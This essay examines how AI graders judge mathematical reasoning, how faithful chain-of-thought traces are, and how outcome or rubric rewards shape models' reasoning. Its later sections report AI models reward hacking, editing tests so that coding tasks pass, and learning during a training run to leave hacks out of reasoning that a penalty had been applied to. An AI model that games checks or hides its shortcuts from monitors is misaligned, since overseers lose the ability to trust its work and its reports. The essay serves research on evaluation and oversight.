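A modest sample would be enough for such a study if the effect is large. Guo and colleagues had 58 correct olympiad answers with sound reasoning and 59 without. Retesting a sample of that size on changed versions of the problems would probably reveal a difference of 25 percentage points between the two groups, but could easily miss one of 10. Without such evidence, an evaluator who wants to predict performance should use a model's score on well-chosen changed problems. Subtracting every answer with flawed reasoning from the original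 score would assume that the model could not repeat any of those successes.

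## Whether graders can tell sound reasoning from unsound

Anyone who wants to deny credit for right answers reached by unsound reasoning first has to find them. Mathematicians can read solutions one by one, but they are slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use language models instead. Sun and colleagues found that even a model that can solve a problem often can't grade someone else's flawed solution to it when that solution ends in the right answer.

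To build VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning), Sun and colleagues took correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning without changing the final answer. Some of the 1,001 damaged solutions use circular reasoning, such as the one that arrives at 20 trucks through a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". Others rely on a fact that the problem no longer states, leave out a step, or jumble the order of the steps.

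Nine models marked each solution from 0 to 3, with instructions to judge only the reasoning. Any mark below 3 counted as catching the flaw. As controls, the models also marked 861 sound solutions and 861 flawed solutions with wrong answers, and they solved the same 861 problems themselves.

Although every model solved at least 94.7 percent of the problems, GPT-5 caught only 51.6 percent of the flaws in VAIR, and o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, caught 25.2 percent. The best grader, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4 percent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 78.9 percent. All nine gave full marks to between 90.5 and 96.6 percent of the sound solutions, so even the weaker graders could partly tell sound solutions from flawed ones.

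The researchers also recruited 195 American adults, who each solved three problems and graded three solutions of each type. They solved 80.8 percent of the problems and caught 74.5 percent of the VAIR flaws, a difference of about 6 points. The difference was at least 11 points for Claude Fable 5, although it caught more flaws than people did. The comparison is rough because people saw only elementary problems, while the models' figures include competition mathematics.

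### How the right answer sways the grader

The models gave full marks to no more than 2.6 percent of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. This alone proves little, because those solutions contained different mistakes, and a grader can reject a wrong answer without finding the faulty step. Sun and colleagues ran a better test, in which they took VAIR solutions that four open models had wrongly accepted and changed only the final answer, by adding 1. The models then rejected between 50.5 and 87.3 percent of them. Changing only a model's internal representation of the answer had a broadly similar effect.

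Most of these solutions had therefore passed because their answers were correct, but rejecting them once the answers were wrong does not show that the graders detected the bad reasoning. GPT-oss-20B passed a solution that simplified an algebraic expression by citing an invented "Axiom of Distributional Necessity". When the first term of the answer was changed from 21a⁵ to 22a⁵, the model rejected the solution because of the coefficient, not the axiom.

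The graders' responses suggest that they mistakenly passed solutions in two ways. Sometimes a grader solved the problem itself, found that the answers matched, and approved the rest. At other times it identified a missing step and supplied it. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the pupil has to find the distance between the stops. The damaged solution works out that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the answer, 25, without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the omission but wrote that the pupil had "internally used" the missing figure, and gave full marks. In a problem about matchbox cars, a grader also gave credit for an equation that the pupil hadn't written.

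These graders were told to apply the sound-reasons rule but applied the tipsy coachman rule instead. They found support for the answer in the problem and treated that support as the pupil's own reasoning.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a student's proof that applied a valid theorem to a graph the student had defined wrongly, which made the argument meaningless. One AI-written response justified a mark of 6 by saying that the student had implicitly corrected the definition partway through, but the proof contains no such correction. Ordinary AI graders also overrated the proof, because they added up marks for separate parts even though the first error undermined the rest. Asking them several times and taking a majority vote did not help, since they made the same mistake each time.

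Some AI graders identify the main error in a student's solution but still give too high a mark. This happened in two examples from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares AI graders with experts on solutions written by people. Clearer marking instructions might fix this, but they would not help a grader that missed the error.

Models trained to score each step separately have the same weakness. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, rejected 93.8 percent of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8 percent of those in VAIR. Sun and colleagues suspect that this is partly caused by training labels based on whether a model goes on to reach the right answer, because a strong model can repair a gap in the reasoning and still get there.

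Confident language can mislead graders, as a correct answer can. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that announced a success when they had failed. Five AI judges tended to rate conversations that ended in confident language as successful, whether or not the agent had succeeded. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge would have picked out the false one at most 65 percent of the time. Comparing the final database with the correct one would have exposed all of these failures, so for this purpose outcome-only grading was far more reliable than reading the trace.

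### Whether a jumbled or missing step is a real flaw

The low scores on VAIR come largely from two of the four kinds of flaw. The table shows the share of each kind that two open models caught.

| Flaw | Solutions in VAIR | Caught by GPT-oss-20B | Caught by Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 256 | 93.7% | 100.0% |
| Missing premise | 258 | 68.2% | 73.2% |
| Missing step | 228 | 41.1% | 37.5% |
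| Jumbled steps | 259 | 22.8% | 50.0% |

A grader that caught every circular argument and missing premise but ignored every missing or jumbled step would score 514 out of 1,001, or 51 percent, almost exactly GPT-5's score. GPT-5 probably did not divide the solutions so neatly, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on whether missing or jumbled steps should count as errors.

One jumbled solution answers a problem about Jake, who watches a 52-hour show over five days. It begins by adding 22 and 11 hours, and only later shows where those numbers came from. Every calculation is correct, and GPT-5.4 gave it full marks while noting that the order was not ideal. That was a mistake under the rubric, which includes an example of a jumbled solution scored 1 out of 3. But a pupil who writes down the right intermediate numbers has almost certainly worked them out and will probably solve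 the next problem too, so a grader who wants to predict performance has little reason to deduct marks.

Missing steps vary more in difficulty. Any reader can supply Henry's subtraction, and a school examiner would probably not mind if it were missing. But the step missing from an olympiad solution may be the hardest part of the problem. A grader should forgive a gap only if filling it is routine for someone at the level the test is meant to measure.

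Passing a solution with a missing premise is much harder to excuse, because the solution would get no credit even under the record rule. Yet both open models passed more than a quarter of these solutions.

Some evidence suggests that graders detect jumbled steps but accept the solutions anyway. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on GPT-oss-20B's internal activations, and it identified 84.0 percent of the jumbled solutions as invalid. But in another of their analyses, such classifiers did little better than chance on solutions the model had wrongly accepted. The two results are hard to reconcile, since the model had wrongly accepted most of the jumbled solutions.

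### Pupils who use a wrong rule

VAIR's flaws are artificial, but Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, studied pupils' real mistakes on Eedi, a mathematics teaching platform. Expert raters had labelled 20,964 answers to 15 multiple-choice questions, along with the short explanation given for each answer. In 343 cases (1.6 percent), the pupil reached the correct answer through incorrect reasoning.

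For example, a pupil asked for (−8) − (−5) might subtract 5 from 8 and make the result negative because the question contains negatives. This gives −3, which is correct. The same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), but the answer is 3. The first question and one about equivalent fractions accounted for 71 percent of the cases. Question writers could therefore remove much of the problem by trying common wrong rules on each question and changing the numbers if one gives the right answer.

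Gemini 3 Flash caught 83.6 percent of the flawed explanations behind correct answers and accepted 94.0 percent of the sound ones. Because such flawed explanations are rare, Imran and Bulathwela estimate that the model would raise about four false alarms for each genuine detection. That estimate seems to include alarms on wrong answers, which an answer key could remove first. Out of 1,000 responses, about 600 are correct and sound, and 16 are correct but flawed. The model would catch about 13 of the 16 and wrongly flag at most 36 of the 600, which is under three false alarms per detection. At that rate, a teacher would still need to check the flags.

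Imran and Bulathwela also tested Gemini 3 Flash on AI-written competition solutions in which people had marked the errors. It caught 93.5 percent of the flawed solutions when the final answer was wrong and 83 percent when the answer was right. The difference is in the same direction as in VAIR but much smaller than GPT-5's, perhaps because these solutions contain ordinary errors instead of missing or jumbled steps.

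*The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a follow-up by the same two researchers, adds a third verdict for explanations that are too short to judge. The pupil then gets another question, such as a similar problem on which the rule they are suspected of using would give a wrong answer. An appellate court similarly sends a case back when the record is too incomplete to decide it. The researchers have not yet tried these follow-up questions on pupils. Using the three verdicts, an open model, Gemma 4, caught 84 percent of the flawed explanations but raised about eight false alarms for each one it caught. When given a description of the expected method, it wrongly rejected 18.0 percent of sound explanations, down from 25.4 percent, and caught just as many flawed ones.

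### Explanations that models wrote to be wrong

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models answer questions correctly but give a wrong explanation. Each model then judged its own work without being told that the explanation was meant to be wrong. Overall, the models recognised a right answer with wrong reasoning 79 percent of the time. GPT-4o did so every time, but GPT-5 did so only 47 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

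The study does not show that GPT-4o is the better grader. The expected verdict was always "yes, the reasoning is wrong", so a model inclined to say yes would do well. GPT-5 may also have failed to make its explanations wrong, in which case it was right to accept them. The study has no independent check on the explanations that could settle this.

When the models had to write incomplete explanations instead, they recognised them only 46 percent of the time. The example in the instructions shows why this figure is hard to interpret. The question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the supposedly incomplete explanation is that only 11 is not divisible by 2 or 3. But that explanation is complete, because every composite number below 25 has a factor of 2 or 3. If researchers can misjudge a one-line argument, some of the disagreement between graders must come from the difficulty of deciding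 what counts as a gap.

### What a grader's flag is worth

The Eedi result is an instance of a general problem. Let s be the share of correct answers that are unsound, c the share of unsound ones that the grader catches, and f the share of sound ones that it wrongly fails. The share of its flags that are right is:

sc / [sc + (1 − s)f]

Suppose a grader catches 83 percent of correct answers that rest on unsound reasoning and wrongly fails 9.5 percent of those that rest on sound reasoning. The first rate is close to Claude Fable 5's on VAIR. The second is GPT-6 Astra's, the highest of the nine models, so this hypothetical grader is somewhat worse than the best real one. The table shows its results on 1,000 correct answers.

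| Unsound answers | Unsound answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Flags that are right | Answers passed that are unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 94 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 83 | 86 | 49% | 2% |
| 500 | 415 | 48 | 90% | 16% |

If half the answers are unsound, as Guo and colleagues found for olympiad problems, about nine in ten flags are correct. If only 1 percent are unsound, which is roughly what Yeadon and colleagues found for physics answers that relied on an error, more than nine in ten flags are wrong. At that rate, an evaluator who subtracted every flagged answer would remove 102 of a model's 1,000 successes, although only 10 were unsound.

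Imperfect flags can still be useful. With 100 unsound answers, an expert would need to reread only the 169 flagged solutions to find 83 of them. An evaluator who wants only the overall rate can also correct for the grader's errors. If the grader flags a share F of the answers, the formula is:

s = (F − f) / (c − f)

In the middle row F is 0.1685, and the formula gives (0.1685 − 0.095) / (0.83 − 0.095), or 10 percent. The formula works only if c and f are measured on solutions similar to the ones being graded. A grader that catches 83 percent of planted errors may catch far fewer of the subtle ones that strong models make, so evaluators should have experts mark a sample of the real solutions first.

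### Whether the trace shows the actual reasons

Even a perfect reader can judge only the written reasoning, which is not enough to apply the actual-reasons rule. Barez and colleagues count a trace as faithful only if it affects the answer and includes every important influence on it. A faithful trace can still contain bad reasoning, as when a pupil openly uses the invalid method of crossing out the sixes.

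Many researchers rely on traces being faithful. Barez and colleagues used a model to classify 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning. In 21.7 percent of them, the method or safety argument depended on treating that reasoning as an account of the model's computation.

A common way to test faithfulness is to plant a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave three small models hints, such as that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. In at least 80 percent of the cases where a model switched to the hinted option, its trace never mentioned the hint.

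Zaman and Srivastava do not think this proves the traces were unfaithful. No short text can list everything that influences a model, so a trace may leave out the hint and still describe part of what happened. To test this, they took the traces that omitted the hint, replaced each one with three dots, and asked for the answer again. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases, and in one setting in 60 percent, so in those cases the trace had affected the answer.

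Over 16 attempts, one model had about a 90 percent chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the other two had less than a 50 percent chance. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was less obvious, such as black squares next to the suggested option.

This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a cover-up, and Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem. But it is less reassuring for a grader, who usually reads only one trace. If the hint decided the answer, a trace that omits it is a misleading account of how the model succeeded, even if the written steps also had some effect. However, hint tests are only indirect evidence about unsound successes, because the hint in this study always pointed away from the model's original answer, and so usually towards a wrong one.

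In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when a model settles on its answer. They trained classifiers to predict the final answer from the internal activations of two large models as the models wrote. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the classifiers could predict the answer long before someone reading the trace could. Stopping the models early on these questions saved up to 80 percent of the text with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions it saved up to 30 percent, which suggests that more of the writing was needed there.

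Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, similarly found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop writing, and that later steps don't change it. An error after that step cannot have produced the answer, and a careful-looking check at the end may have had no chance of changing it, but a grader who sees only the text cannot tell where that step is.

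The results on hard questions fit earlier findings, reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the reasoning to get the answer. But a shortcut can remove that need, as the hint did in the trigonometry problem that a model solved backwards. A question's difficulty is therefore least reliable as a sign of a faithful trace when the model has a shortcut, which is the case that worries evaluators most.

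Evaluators could expose such a case by removing the hint and asking again, but only if they suspected it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

How a model found an argument matters less when the user wants the argument itself, and computers can check some arguments without judging style or plausibility. Puduppully and colleagues, for example, used a program to check traces on artificial school problems. In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A trace that adds the manatees where it should add the glands gets the right total, but the program rejects it because that step uses the wrong quantity. The program does not check whether a step should add or multiply its quantities, so a trace can pass and still end in a wrong answer.

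Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, is much more thorough. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. A proof with a missing step fails, even if its conclusion is familiar.

The main remaining risk is that the theorem in the file is not the one the evaluator meant. Lean's ordinary division of whole numbers rounds down, so 13/39 and 1/9 both equal 0. If an evaluator writes 13/39 = 1/9 as a statement about whole numbers, Lean will accept a proof of the wrong answer that the pupil got by crossing out the threes. The same equation is false for fractions, so it has no valid proof when the evaluator writes it that way.

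An impossible assumption causes similar trouble. No whole number n makes 16/65 equal to 1/n. A theorem stating that any such n must be 5 is therefore true, because no n exists to contradict it, and so is one stating that any such n must be 7. The kernel would accept correct proofs of both.

Evaluators can reduce the risk by settling the formal statement before the model starts, so that the model cannot change it, and by asking a second person to compare it with the original problem. One statement is far quicker to read than a long proof. But the second person must take the same care as a grader of VAIR, because someone who already believes the theorem may not notice that the formal version states something else.

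## What happens when reasoning is graded during training

Training adjusts a model to make rewarded solutions more likely, so a grading rule that credits a flawed method can lead the model to use that method regularly. When an examiner gives a pupil a mark for reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, the score is too high, but the mark doesn't change the pupil's method.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempts, and the program strengthens whatever scored well. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer or end state. A *process reward* depends at least partly on how the model got there. One popular method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt with the group:

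advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The table shows four invented attempts at 16/64. Its process reward is 1 only if the answer and the reasoning are both right.

| Attempt | Answer | Outcome reward | Advantage | Process reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides top and bottom by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |
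| Crosses out the sixes | 1/4 | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Divides by 16 but miscalculates | 1/3 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Guesses | 1/8 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

The outcome reward strengthens division and crossing out equally, while the process reward strengthens only division. A more generous process reward could also give the third attempt part marks for its method, as school examiners do.

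### How rewarding answers became standard

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers alone with feedback on reasoning steps, using school mathematics problems. Both produced about the same number of correct answers, but getting the steps right as well required feedback on the steps or a grader that imitated it. In their best system, 3.4 percent of correct answers had flawed reasoning, down from a previous best of 14.0 percent.

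In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used graders to pick the best of many solutions to harder competition problems. A grader trained on step-by-step labels picked a correct solution for 78 percent of the problems, compared with 72 percent for one trained on final answers. The experiment did not test what a model learns when a grader rewards it.

Developers nevertheless went on to rely mainly on grading final answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes rewarding models for automatically checkable answers as the standard way to train them to reason, but notes that the method is limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. Multiple-choice questions can extend it to other fields, but they make lucky correct answers more common. In *Gazal-R1* (2025), Adly, Samy and Fawzy trained a medical model this way and warn that it can reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning.

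### The Miracle Steps study

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on outcome rewards, giving it 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training then examined its solutions to 170 problems and sorted the flawed reasoning behind correct answers into six types.

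| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0, and it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crosses out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares the rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct x = 1003 after some confused steps, without justification | 21 |
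| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the largest one happens to be | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the size of x | 15 |

In one example of a miracle step, a model solves its own faulty equation and gets −827, then gives the correct answer, 73, on the next line. To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the benchmark. Answers in the AIME, one of the four benchmarks, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one about 6 percent of the time.

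The correct answer was among the 64 for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 percent for the other types. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some answers before this training began, though they acknowledge the evidence is only a correlation. If they are right, the model gets the same outcome reward for remembering an answer as for working it out.

Their alternative was a rubric reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point marking scheme for each training problem, with instructions to accept any valid method and to require explicit links between steps. Gemini then marked sample solutions, and a second small model learned to reproduce its marks. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B again from the same starting point, using the second model's marks as the reward instead of the correct-answer check.

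On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the rubric-trained model solved 62.6 percent and the outcome-trained model 26.7 percent. Each model had 1,024 attempts per problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt had both a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini judged sound. When only the answer had to be correct, the figures were 83.9 and 57.9 percent. The rubric-trained model therefore also found more correct answers, which it could not have done just by writing more convincing explanations.

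The kinds of flaw changed too. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, while errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer solutions, which leave more room for small slips. These counts are somewhat biased in favour of the rubric reward because they leave out flawed solutions that Gemini had given full marks.

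One problem shows why the change in type matters. Each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, shifts it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The outcome-trained model undid six single steps instead of six rounds, which took it back only two rounds. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1), because every two rounds return the point to where it was. With five rounds, the same method would give (−7, 1) instead of the correct answer, (7, 3).

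The rubric-trained model proved that two rounds cancel out, then wrote one wrong coordinate while checking its answer. Both solutions count as flawed, but only the outcome-trained model's method would fail on the five-round version.

The annotators' own verdicts suggest a smaller improvement in the share of flawed solutions. They found flaws in 152 of 403 correct answers from the outcome-trained model (38 percent) and 153 of 457 from the rubric-trained model (33 percent). The share fell because the rubric-trained model produced a larger number of sound solutions, while the number of flawed ones barely changed.

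Gemini caught 97 percent of the solutions that people considered flawed, but it also flagged 17 percent of those they considered sound. This false-alarm rate was nearly the same for both models, so Gemini's automatic checking probably made both look worse without favouring either.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from grading the reasoning. The rubrics contained a stronger model's knowledge of what each solution needed, while the outcome reward contained only the answer. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of Gemini's help. Also, 17.6 percent of the solutions that the small grader marked 10 out of 10 were flawed, and training on its marks would reinforce those solutions too.

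### Whether rewarding answers also improves reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding only correct final answers still favours sound reasoning, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often.

Let w be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, a the chance that a sound attempt ends in the right answer, and b the chance that an unsound one does. The average reward is m = wa + (1 − w)b. Compared with that average, the two groups receive:

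Sound attempts: a − m = (1 − w)(a − b)

Unsound attempts: b − m = −w(a − b)

As long as a is greater than b, sound attempts receive a higher reward than the overall average, and unsound ones receive a lower reward, when each group is averaged. Suppose that 40 percent of attempts are sound, and that sound attempts succeed 90 percent of the time and unsound ones 30 percent. The overall average reward is 0.54. Sound attempts average 0.36 above that and unsound ones 0.24 below. Training still strengthens each lucky success as much as any other correct answer, but the failures of other unsound attempts outweigh that effect.

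The argument is convincing for guesses, which mostly fail, but weaker for shortcuts, because b averages over every kind of bad reasoning. In the example, a shortcut that works 70 percent of the time earns more than the average of 0.54, so training strengthens it. If the model improves until its average passes 0.70, training starts to weaken the shortcut. But a shortcut that always works on the training problems, as crossing out digits does on 16/64 and 19/95, never falls below the average. Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail, and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

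A model also learns nothing from an outcome reward on a problem once all its attempts are correct. Every reward then equals the average, so no attempt has an advantage, however bad its reasoning. Wen and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained a model themselves. After 180 steps, it answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of the solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

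To measure progress, they adapted a common score called Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. Their version, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if its chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, is also right. Two of the four attempts at 16/64 in the earlier table have the right answer, but only one has sound reasoning. If someone picks two of the four at random, the chance of getting at least one right answer (Pass@2) is 5/6, or about 83 percent, and the chance of getting the sound solution (CoT-Pass@2) is 1/2.

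Wen and colleagues compared an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, with a version that other researchers had trained on outcome rewards, and the result depended on which score they used. On Pass@K, the original model caught up when given enough attempts at AIME problems. Some researchers had concluded from this pattern that such training adds no new ability. On CoT-Pass@K, however, the trained version stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

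The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third, which included many physics problems. Another model judged the reasoning, and it has the weaknesses common to such graders. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and reported results under both strict and lenient ways of combining its verdicts.

Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after training on outcomes, while Mang and colleagues compared training on outcomes with training on rubrics. Both findings can therefore be true. Rewarding answers can improve a model's reasoning, and a good rubric can improve it further.

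### When a penalty changes only the words

Grading what a model writes can also change the writing without changing the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning during the run. But features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Cheng (2026) quotes the report's main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

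Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, mentioning 89 in its reasoning and leaving out 11. If shortcuts rose by 26 percent, as signs of hacking did, it would have taken 126 by the end, mentioning 80 and leaving out 46. This estimate is rough because signs of hacking are not confirmed cases. Still, anyone who judged the run by the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

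In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning made the model stop mentioning hacking in the other run. But Google studied a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ in other training runs. Cheng also notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which may make such concealment easier to learn.

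The loss matters because the reasoning is useful evidence while the model still writes it openly. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers report that a model that read an agent's reasoning detected reward hacking much better than one that saw only the agent's actions and outputs. Penalizing the reasoning can destroy that advantage.

A model can avoid Google's penalty for mentioning a shortcut by not mentioning it, but to earn full marks under the rubric reward, it has to include a derivation. It could still remember the answer and write a valid derivation afterwards, which would satisfy the sound-reasons rule but not the actual-reasons rule.

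### How to keep measurement separate from reward

Reading a model's reasoning to measure the model does not train it to write differently, provided that the results never affect its training. The simplest safeguard is to separate the reasoning a model writes while working on a problem from the work it submits, and to give the reward program only the submitted work. Evaluators can then read the reasoning. Developers can still grade proofs during training, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeekMath-V2, because the proof is the work the user asked for.

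Developers can grade private reasoning by accident, as Google did with its penalty. They can test for this before training by adding an admission of cheating to the private reasoning in a finished attempt and scoring it again. If the reward changes, some part of the grader has access to text that should be hidden from it.

Measurements can also affect training indirectly. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one whose reasoning looks cleanest. No version was rewarded for its reasoning, but the choice still favours a version that hides its shortcuts well. The same can happen if the developer keeps adjusting training until a monitor stops raising alarms. Evaluators should therefore reserve some problems and at least one grading method for the final assessment, and not use them to choose between versions.

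They should also compare the reasoning with evidence that does not depend on it. Google could see the problem in its run because it tracked signs of hacking in the solutions as well as mentions of hacking in the reasoning. If the mentions fall while the signs hold steady or increase, the reasoning has become a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour.

Developers can discourage many shortcuts without grading the reasoning. They could reward a correct answer for 16/64 only if the model also simplifies 13/39 correctly, so that crossing out matching digits no longer gets the reward. For the train puzzles in Helff and colleagues' work, developers could reward only rules that still work after the trains are renamed. Developers have to think of a shortcut before they can choose a change that blocks it, and private reasoning that has never affected a reward is a good place to look for ideas.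 If they read there that a model has been passing coding tasks by editing the tests, they should make the tests impossible to edit, without penalizing the model for admitting it.
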